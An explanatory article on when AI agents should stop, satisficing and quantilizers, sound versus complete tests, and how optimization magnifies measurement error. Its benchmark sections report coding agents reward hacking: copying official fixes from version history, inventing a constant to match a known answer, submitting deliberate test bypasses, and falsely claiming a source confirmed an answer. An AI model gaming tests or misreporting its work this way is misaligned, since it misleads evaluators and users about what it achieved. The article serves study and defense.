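Even with good evidence, a system's estimate that it has met its objective rarely reaches 100%, so something else has to determine when it stops. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose Mickey programs the broom to maximize an expected score, where the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Extra water earns no extra points, but if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, its expected score is only 0.999. Another bucket might raise that to 0.9995 by guarding against a leak or the possibility that "full" means slightly above the brim. The broom therefore keeps fetching water while the workshop floods.

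Subtracting 0.001 from the broom's score for each bucket would end this, since the next bucket adds only 0.0005. The flood still wouldn't lower the score unless Mickey thought to include a penalty for it.

### The cost of continuing

The internal reward in Murphy's design, where the agent itself declares a goal done, leads to a general stopping rule. Suppose the robot has chosen its next action, which brings the step reward r, and only has to decide whether to declare the goal done at the same time. With σ as its estimate that the goal is met, its two options are worth

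done: σr + (1 − σ)r_min

continue: r + E[V]

Here r_min is the penalty for a false declaration, and E[V] is the expected value of carrying on as well as possible from the next state. Declaring done is at least as good as continuing when

(1 − σ)(r − r_min) ≤ −E[V].

The left side is the expected loss from declaring the task done too soon, and the right side is the expected loss from continuing. If the step reward is −1, the penalty −100 and the continuation value −5, the robot should stop once 99(1 − σ) is at most 5, that is, when σ is at least about 0.95. A continuation value of −5 could represent three more steps of checking, which contribute −3, followed by a remaining doubt of 2%, which contributes about −2.

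If the robot neither gains nor loses by continuing, the right side is zero and only certainty is enough, as with the cauldron. If it gains by continuing, for instance because someone pays it by the minute, it should never declare the goal done.

After seeing the bare counter, the kitchen robot is 77% sure that the dishes are done. Stopping there has an expected loss of about 23, so it should check the load sensor in the dishwasher. A reading of "full" raises the estimate to 96% and lowers the loss to about 4, so it can stop. But a robot that never considered the cupboard reaches 96% from the picture alone and stops without checking the sensor, because the rule accounts for the doubt in σ but not for errors in σ.

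The robot's present estimate, 77%, equals the average of the estimates it could have after reading the sensor, weighted by their probabilities. The sensor will read "full" about 62% of the time, raising the estimate to 96%, and otherwise the estimate will fall to 47%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a study of when language-model agents should hand a problem on, proves this property for its own model and warns that people often misread it as meaning that waiting is worthless. The reading is valuable because it determines whether the robot stops, as it does at 96%, or opens the cupboard, as it does at 47%.

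A rule that uses only the present estimate ignores the value of continuing. The full solution works backwards from the deadline, comparing stopping with the best continuation at each step. *STARE* (2026) applies this approach to agents that answer questions about long videos, and relates it to Abraham Wald's sequential test, a statistical method for deciding when to stop collecting data.

### When language-model agents stop

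Most language-model agents don't use such a calculation. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that the model's own output usually ends the run. In some frameworks, this happens when the model replies without calling a tool, and in others when it calls a completion tool. Many also limit the number of turns, but reaching the limit isn't evidence that the task is complete.

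Agents sometimes stop too early and sometimes continue after the task is done. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that stopped after four turns, about 65 seconds, with a hypothesis and a way to test it, but without running an experiment. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tested agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, one agent created a new Excel sheet as asked but didn't declare the task done and kept adding sheets. Stopping too early, repeating an action or continuing to no effect accounted for 19.1% of the 2,148 attempts that completed only part of a task.

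*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures what continued work achieves by replaying about 6,000 runs by eight open models on software repairs. It scores the intermediate versions of each repair with tests that the agent never saw. In the mini-SWE-agent harness, Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, and this extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of these runs, the model submitted the repair it already had when its tests first passed. In the SWE-agent harness, work after the first pass made up 66% of the cost.

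Some of this caution is reasonable, because the hidden tests failed in about 30% of runs where the agent's own tests had passed. Stopping at the first pass saved 24% to 31% of the cost but lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. In a replication, waiting until the same repair had passed twice saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the share solved by an estimated 1 point, though the true loss could be more than 2 points.

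Yang and colleagues split the loss from any such rule into three factors:

loss in tasks solved = share of runs stopped × share of those whose repair would have changed × net gain per change

With the two-pass rule, Qwen3.6-27B lost 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. Changes after the stopping point were about equally useful in both, but the model made them in 40% of the stopped runs in SWE-agent and only 10% in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more repairs than they fixed, so stopping early raised the share of tasks solved by 0.9 points. Whether two passing tests are enough evidence to stop therefore depends partly on what the agent would do next.

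Asking the agent whether to submit did not solve the problem. When its tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of cases. In the cases where it carried on, the repair already passed the hidden tests 61% to 72% of the time. A stopping rule with perfect hindsight could have saved 75% of this model's cost in mini-SWE-agent, and almost half of that saving would have come from abandoning runs that never succeeded.

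Agents may also fail to act on a correct judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. When the tool was failing, the agents judged its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

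Zhang and colleagues also told agents the penalty for continuing, which the stopping rule above requires. A correct answer earned 1 point and each search lost 0.05, but the three smallest models still continued until their last permitted action. When a written instruction told agents to stop after five useless results, they followed it only partly, if at all. When the harness enforced the instruction by allowing them only to answer, every model succeeded more often with a failing tool.

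An outside rule can also prevent an agent from stopping too soon. Liu (2026), *When May an Agent Stop?*, lets an agent declare a task complete only if it links every required claim to recorded evidence and a program can recompute the claimed values from that evidence. In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, this design never declared completion without support, while a controller that relied on a critic did so 40 times. The design completed 97 of 132 tasks with proper support, compared with 92 for the controller, and used about 0.9 more turns per run. A language model that read the full record stopped too early in 18 of the 66 runs and did not stop in 21 of 66 other runs that were ready to finish.

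Liu's guarantee depends on the designer writing a list of required claims and on an honest record of the evidence. All the tasks were synthetic questions about data, and each had an exact answer. There is no similar way to recompute whether the dishes in a kitchen are clean.

### Satisficing

These rules decide when a run ends, but they don't limit what an agent does to reach its goal before then. Several proposals change how the agent chooses, so that it no longer looks for the highest possible score. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. With a level of 0.95, the broom could leave the cauldron as soon as it was 95% sure that it was full.

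In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong objects that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its required level of expected utility by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so it yields at least as much expected utility as a satisficer would. Rewriting itself may also be simpler for the satisficer than carrying out a complicated plan of its own.

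A reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10.

| Sally's way of choosing | If she loses | If she wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer: takes the first acceptable prize | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
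| Maximizer: holds out for the best prize | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Before the toss, she can bring her average up to 9 only by becoming a maximizer. Other readers replied that she could commit to the whole strategy in advance without rewriting herself. Armstrong answered that she would then already be behaving like a maximizer. But this holds only when the best strategy is the only one that reaches the level. A satisficer that has already reached its level has no need to change.

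Some readers preferred to cap the utility, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. This avoids an odd result of Armstrong's definition, which accepts a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips because the expected number is 10. But an agent with capped utility still maximizes expected utility, as the broom does, so it may keep counting its nine paperclips forever.

Satisficing also depends on an accurate estimate near the chosen level. If the options an agent rates at 95% succeed only 60% of the time, it will stop too soon. The definition doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes, so filling the cauldron by flooding the workshop is as acceptable as filling it carefully.

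### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which she presented at a 2016 workshop, settles that choice using a *base distribution*, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10%, in proportion to their original probabilities.

This makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. In general, a quantilizer that picks from a fraction q of the base distribution has an expected harm of at most 1/q times the base distribution's, for any measure of harm that is never negative. Suppose one in 1,000 of the ways people fill cauldrons floods the workshop, and a flood does 1,000 units of harm. The average harm is then 1 unit for a person and at most 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer. A maximizer that rates flooding highest always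 floods the workshop, doing 1,000 units of harm.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, argues that quantilizers can also avoid Armstrong's objection that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice. If people hardly ever build one, a quantilizer will hardly ever build one either.

The bound on cost holds however wrong the utility estimates are. A guarantee of good results requires more. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the conditions. Suppose the estimator never underrates an action and overrates actions in the base distribution by at most k on average. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least

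its estimated performance − k/q.

For example, if k is 0.02 and q is 0.1, an estimated success rate of 98% guarantees an actual success rate of at least 78%. If q is 0.01, the possible error is 2, which is too large for the guarantee to usefully bound a probability. If the estimator can underrate actions without limit, there is no guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three tasks. But compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, they did clearly better in the hopping task and somewhat worse in the other two.

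Quantilizing also requires someone to specify a base distribution whose ordinary actions are fairly safe. Repeated choices weaken the bound. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses afresh at each of ten steps, it can make a rare sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for quantilizing in sequential problems with a finite number of states.

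### Aiming at a target value

A satisficer may exceed its required level by any amount. The research project SatisfIA designs agents that instead try to make an expected total equal a target, called an *aspiration*. The total might be a number of apples or the probability of ending in an acceptable state.

Such an agent first uses its model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each state. It can achieve any expected total between them by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the policies that produce the two extremes. SatisfIA warns against this method, giving the example of an agent that must restore the pre-industrial average temperature and chooses at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The paper's own algorithm looks for moderate actions. At each step, it combines an action expected to fall at or below the target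 with one expected to reach or exceed it, then passes an adjusted target to the next step.

The project proved that this meets the target on average if the world model is correct. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extended the guarantee to several measures at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. The proof requires a known world with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent, so it doesn't cover a robot that cannot see inside the dishwasher. If the robot's model overestimates its chance of success, the robot will miss the target without detecting the error.

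Meeting a target on average is also weaker than meeting it every time. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent can buy up to one apple a day for two days, and its target is one apple. It tosses a coin each day to decide whether to buy, so half the time it ends up with none or two. An agent that aims for exactly a 95% chance of a full cauldron would have to leave it unfilled one time in twenty, even if it could fill it with certainty. The project therefore also allows a range of targets, but if the range extends to the highest achievable value, the agent is a satisficer again.

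Many policies can meet the same target, and the project aims to choose safer ones among them. Its simple safety measures did not work as intended. In one example, an agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could take at most six a day. Under one measure it took the maximum on the first two days, and under another it put off the work until it had to take the maximum at the end. The project also leaves open how to prevent an agent with a modest target from getting another agent to maximize on its behalf.

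## When passing a test differs from achieving the goal

A coding agent that stops when its tests pass has finished the job only if its program also does what people wanted. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) formally describes how passing a test can differ from achieving the goal, and when the easiest way to pass fails the goal.

### Sound tests and complete tests

Ŝ is the set of outputs that pass a test, and S\* is the set of outputs that meet the intended goal. The test is sound (no false passes) if every output in Ŝ is also in S\*, and complete (no false fails) if every output in S\* is also in Ŝ.

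In Sunehag's example, a program should compute some function, and a test checks its answers on some of the possible inputs. Every correct program passes, so the test is complete, and any program that fails is wrong. The test is not sound, because a program can pass by storing the tested answers and still give a wrong answer to some other input. A test that accepts only programs with a machine-checked proof of correctness is sound if the proved statement captures the goal, but it is not complete, because it rejects correct programs that come without a proof.

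Many practical tests are neither sound nor complete. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, with these invented results:

| | Meets the goal | Does not meet the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 40 | 20 |
| Fails the test | 5 | 35 |

The pass rate is 60%, but the true success rate is 45%. The 40 attempts that pass and meet the goal count towards both rates, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other. What remains is Sunehag's identity:

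pass rate − true success rate = false-pass rate − false-fail rate

Here both sides equal 15 percentage points, since 60 − 45 = 20 − 5. All four rates are shares of all attempts.

The pass rate can only understate the true success rate if the test is sound, and can only overstate it if the test is complete. If the test is neither, false passes and false fails can cancel out. For example, if the table had 20 false fails instead of 5, and only 20 attempts that both failed the test and missed the goal, the pass rate and the true success rate would both be 60%, even though 40 of the 100 verdicts would be wrong.

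### When the cheapest pass fails the goal

An unsound test makes false passes possible. Whether a system produces them depends partly on what they cost. Sunehag measures cost as *work*, the computation a system needs to produce an output, given what it has already stored and what the task tells it. Every least-work pass fails the goal exactly when

least work to pass < least work to pass and also meet the goal.

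Suppose it takes 10 units of work to produce a program that stores the tested answers and 50 to produce one that computes the function. A system that minimizes work will pass the test with the stored answers, saving 40 units. The kitchen robot had the same kind of choice, because hiding the dishes took 10 steps and loading the dishwasher took 60.

A designer can reverse this inequality without making the test sound. If storing each answer takes 1 unit of effort, expanding the test from 10 cases to 60 raises the effort of storing all the answers from 10 units to 60. Writing a program that computes the function is then the easiest way to pass, unless there is another shortcut, but a program with 60 stored answers would still pass. Making the function easier to compute has the same effect, for instance if a software library reduces the effort to 5 units.

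The inequality can also get worse over time. Sunehag points out that a system that has retained the test inputs and answers may need less work to write the program that stores them. If a model saw the answers in training, the work needed might fall from 10 to 2, even if the test stays the same.

This theorem is about systems that minimize work, which real agents do only roughly, if at all. When scores are noisy, picking the highest-scoring of many outputs can also select one that fails the goal, even if doing the task properly takes no more work than a shortcut.

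A sound test can be harder to pass than the goal is to achieve. For example, a test that accepts only correct programs written in machine code is sound, but an agent that fails it may still be able to write a correct program in another language. If a test is complete, anything that achieves the goal will pass it, so an agent that can't pass the test with a given amount of work can't achieve the goal with that amount of work either.

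### Code that passes and code that people can use

Most coding benchmarks score a change to a program by running tests. The program's maintainers apply a broader standard when they decide whether to *merge* the change into the project. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge.

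All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't correctly implement the main function. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task.

Four attempts are too few to measure a rate. METR (2026) ran a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each involve fixing a reported problem in an open-source project. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

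The maintainers' verdicts were noisy too. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the pass rate was still 24 percentage points above the acceptance rate on average, down from 35.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. Under that assumption, the unadjusted gap of 35 points is the false-pass rate, by Sunehag's identity. But what counts as a false pass depends on the goal. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, which would matter to anyone. Others worked but were badly written, which is a failure only if the goal includes maintainable code. The agents also had only one attempt, without the feedback that a human developer usually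 gets. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

The company Cognition turned the broader standard into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an early version combined hidden tests with a grading guide, written by maintainers, that covered correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps the same question. In Anthropic's comparison a month later, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. That score doesn't show how many passing changes a maintainer would reject, because FrontierCode also uses different tasks.

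### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having people screen out unfair tasks from an older benchmark. OpenAI stopped using the new version in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults.

One problem was false fails, where tests rejected working solutions. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had such tests, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. METR had found far fewer false fails. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks. But METR's sample was small, and OpenAI audited tasks where faulty tests were more likely. As models learn to solve the fair tasks, tasks with faulty tests make up a growing share of the remaining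 failures.

The other fault was contamination. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce original human-written fixes, because the tasks come from public code that developers also use for training. Recalling a fix takes almost no work, as in the example where the effort for stored answers falls from 10 to 2.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later reported that frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

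### Unearned passes

Some passes on SWE-Bench Pro came from copying. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. The company calls a pass *unearned* if the agent received full credit without showing the ability the task was meant to measure, and a *violation* only if the record also shows a specific trick, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade.

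The table gives the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks on which at least one passing run was a violation.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The most common trick was to look up the official fix in the project's version history, a record of every change to its code that included the fix for some tasks. A different kind of violation occurred on another benchmark, where the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer and invented a constant that made its calculation produce them.

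Luo and colleagues do not conclude that the newest models are better behaved. Access to the version history and the internet differed between runs, which may explain part of the fall in violations. The comparison also includes only tasks that a model passed, so a task drops out if the model stops copying and then fails. Dropping these tasks explains little of the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

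Language models judged the runs, with a second model challenging each verdict. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 31, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

In other cases, agents passed without earning it because the tests were weak, and there was no clear evidence of cheating. One agent received only the introduction of a web page, claimed that the page directly confirmed its answer, and passed.

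An unearned pass is not always a false pass in Sunehag's sense, because his sets contain outputs. A copied official fix is the same output as the fix itself, so it belongs to both Ŝ and S\*. The copy is enough for someone who only wants the bug repaired, but the score misleads anyone who uses it to predict how the agent will handle a new bug with no fix to copy. To catch this error, a test has to check how the agent produced its output.

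### Cheating that did not pay

An attempt to cheat can also fail. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) gave agents 20 software projects that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting a large program in another language. No combination of agent and model solved more than 30%. In 132 of 1,300 runs (10.2%), the agent submitted work containing a deliberate way around the test. The benchmark's defences stopped all 132, so none earned credit.

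Desai and colleagues also sorted 526 failures on some of the tasks by their main cause.

| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code that did not work | 219 | 41.6% |
| Out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% |
| Stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| Poor checking of its own work | 21 | 4.0% |

The third row includes every failure that showed any sign of cheating, whatever else had gone wrong. The last row also covers less than it appears to, because 524 of the 526 failures showed some weakness in checking.

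Among the models with the most runs, GPT-5.5 submitted a way around the test most often, in 26% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 least often, in 0.5%. These figures are lower bounds, because the audit could find only cheating that left traces. It would have missed an agent that left no sign of fitting its program to the visible tests and also passed the hidden ones.

### How test builders reduce false passes

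Some false passes happen because different people write the instruction and the test, and the two don't match. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) cite a benchmark on which an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, because the test accepts an empty response. In their method, a program generates the instruction, the starting data, a reference solution and the test from a single mathematical specification of a business task.

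They then check that each test gives zero credit for doing nothing and full credit for the reference solution, which was true for all 300 of their tasks. This rules out one possible false pass and one possible false fail per task. The check can't reveal a specification that misdescribes the business, since the instruction and the test would share the mistake.

Another defence is to limit the agent's access to the test. In *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long software projects, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) rebuild each program from its source code in a separate environment, so the agent cannot supply a finished program that differs from the code. They run the agent's code without permission to read the expected answers or write its own score. They also hide most graded cases and, for tasks about speed, generate new inputs during grading.

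While trying to exploit their own tests, the researchers wrote an encryption routine that saved its outputs and returned them when an input was repeated. The test measured it as 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The test now changes the inputs on every timed call, so saving outputs no longer helps.

The choice of test cases also matters. In a task about laying out web pages, one setting has the same correct value for most elements, so a program that always returned that value could collect many points. The test therefore gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct.

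Test builders can also use agents to look for weaknesses in their tests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), reports an audit of 1,860 tasks in which agents were told to cheat and succeeded on 22%. The researchers then built a repair loop. They first move the test to a separate environment that receives only the files the test needs. One agent, which can read the test's code, then tries to pass without doing the task. Another agent repairs the test, and the first attacks the repaired version.

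The separate environment can prevent much of the cheating by itself. When Claude Opus 5 was told to cheat without seeing the test's code, the separate environment cut its success rate from 93% to 3% on 53 tasks that reward fast programs for graphics chips. On 102 command-line tasks, it cut the rate only from 70% to 30%, and the repair loop then lowered it to 12%.

### The price in false fails

A stricter test shrinks Ŝ, the set of outputs that pass. This can remove false passes, but it may also exclude outputs that meet the goal. Zeng and colleagues measured both effects with Claude Opus 5 on the 102 command-line tasks. Their full method accepts a repair only if a reviewing model approves it, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task.

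| Version of the tests | Honest attempts that pass | Cheating that succeeds without the test's code | Cheating that succeeds with the test's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Repaired, with these checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Repaired, without these checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Without the checks, the repaired tests stopped slightly more cheating, but the pass rate for honest attempts was about 20 percentage points lower. Even with the checks, the repaired tests failed to stop most attacks by an agent that could read their code.

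A repair can reduce the number of passes by removing a shortcut, without making the test unfair. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, agents had to reconstruct a model of an industrial robot, and three AI models had found a finished description online. The repair blocked the internet, which left the harder task that the designers intended. Only one fresh attempt then passed, by Claude Fable 5, which worked out the robot's joints from the supplied shapes.

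Repeating an old attack is not enough to show that a repair works. In another task, Luo and colleagues removed access to protected test material from the version history, and the recorded attack no longer worked. But a readable copy remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts succeeded in reading it.

A repaired test can also reject correct solutions even when all the old honest ones pass. In one of Zeng and colleagues' repairs, all 11 known solutions still passed, so the new test looked fair. A fresh agent then solved the task correctly in a way that needed one more file, but its solution failed because the repaired test no longer collected that file.

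## How optimization magnifies errors in the measure

A system that minimizes work fails the goal when a shortcut is easier than the task, but optimization can also go wrong without a shortcut. If a householder tries 1,000 cleaning routines and keeps the one with the highest camera score, that score will probably overstate how well the routine cleans. Similarly, the robot's goal selector tended to pick goals whose satisfaction the model overestimated.

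This is one form of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it. The kitchen examples are invented.

| Mechanism | What happens | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (*regressional*) | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | The winning routine had flattering light |
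| Extreme cases (*extremal*) | The proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in the extreme ones that optimization reaches | The barest counter has lost its kettle and toaster |
| Broken causal link (*causal*) | Acting on the proxy leaves the goal unchanged | Running the dishwasher usually means clean dishes, so the robot runs it empty |
| Adversary (*adversarial*) | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | A cleaner paid per plate dirties clean plates |

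Each mechanism needs a different repair. Averaging several photographs would reduce the noise, but it would not reveal that the dishwasher was empty. A measure can fail in extreme cases because it is too simple in a way that matters only there, or because the relationship between the measure and what it measures changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds faster than it was built for.

### The best of a thousand

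To see the effect of noise, suppose a robot generates 1,000 plans and an estimator scores each one. The score is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and the true value and the error both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the highest score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. To find how much of that is true value, we can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

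expected true value = score × Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)]

Both variances are 1, so on average half of the score is true value and half is error.

| Plans to choose from | Highest score | True value of that plan | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The estimator is equally accurate on a typical plan in every row, but its error on the chosen plan grows from 1.1 to 3.4. The chosen plan's true value also keeps rising, so under this kind of noise, optimization gains less than the estimates suggest but does no harm.

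*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests Bayes' rule as the remedy, which here means halving every score. Halving corrects the forecast but doesn't change which plan wins. Bayes' rule can change the winner when some scores are noisier than others. A plan that scores 5 with an error of standard deviation 3 has an expected true value of only 0.5, while a plan that scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 1 has an expected true value of 1. No adjustment recovers the rest of the loss, from 3.2 to 2.3, because the scores lack the information needed. A more accurate estimator would recover some of it, since halving the error's standard deviation raises the chosen plan's true value to 2.9.

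### When a few errors are enormous

The result is much worse if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. Half of the errors are below 1.5, but one in 10,000 is above 100.

The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans now typically scores about 38, almost all of it error, and its true value averages about 0.08. That average is about 0.3 with 100 plans and about 0.003 with a million, so with more search, the chosen plan's true value falls toward that of an average plan.

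*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about the options that score above a threshold as that threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of those options returns to the overall average. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. The result also applies to a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options, so raising its standard could make its choices worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the error's tail determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal or harmful to it.

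Designers usually try to contain such errors by penalizing a policy for departing from its starting point. The standard measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each output of the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the output has become, then average over the new policy's outputs. Training maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

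Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. The following numbers apply their argument to the error distribution above. A policy can raise its average score by about 20 in either of these ways:

| Outputs the policy makes more common | Frequency before | Frequency after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with an error above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
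| Those with an error above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The more extreme the error, the smaller the penalty for exploiting it. The policy behaves as before at least 99% of the time, so its true value hardly changes. With a standard normal error, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 200.

This proves that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores for ordinary generated text looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for so large a divergence. However, they expect that error and true value are not independent in practice, so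 light tails alone don't guarantee a good result. Capping the reward prevents unlimited scores. A pass-or-fail verdict has such a cap, although it can still be wrong.

### Rewards that never disagree

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimization. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when one exists. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

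J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and improving the policy under one can never make it worse under the other.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A plan that scores higher than another under this proxy must lead by at least one room, and the uncounted kitchen can at most cancel that lead. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

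Even the two-room proxy can rank a worse policy higher once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and never cleaning the kitchen is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and always cleaning the kitchen is worth 0.4 under the proxy but 1.4 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. The argument is simplest when the robot can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best or the worst policy. Suppose another policy is as good as a 60% chance of the best policy under the true reward but only as good as a 40% chance under the proxy. A 50% chance of the best policy is then worse than this policy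 under the true reward but better under the proxy, so the rewards are hackable. To avoid this, the two percentages must match for every policy, which makes the rankings identical.

Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because that set still includes small variations. Considering a finite list of policies can help. Skalse and colleagues stated that any such list with at least two different policies allows an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that rules out lists with too little variety. For example, if a list has only two policies and the true reward prefers one, a proxy that ranks them the same way is equivalent, one that reverses them is hackable, and one that ties them is constant.

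The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A dishwashing reward counts as hackable because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Calling a reward hackable therefore means that optimization could exploit it, and experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

### True reward rises, then falls

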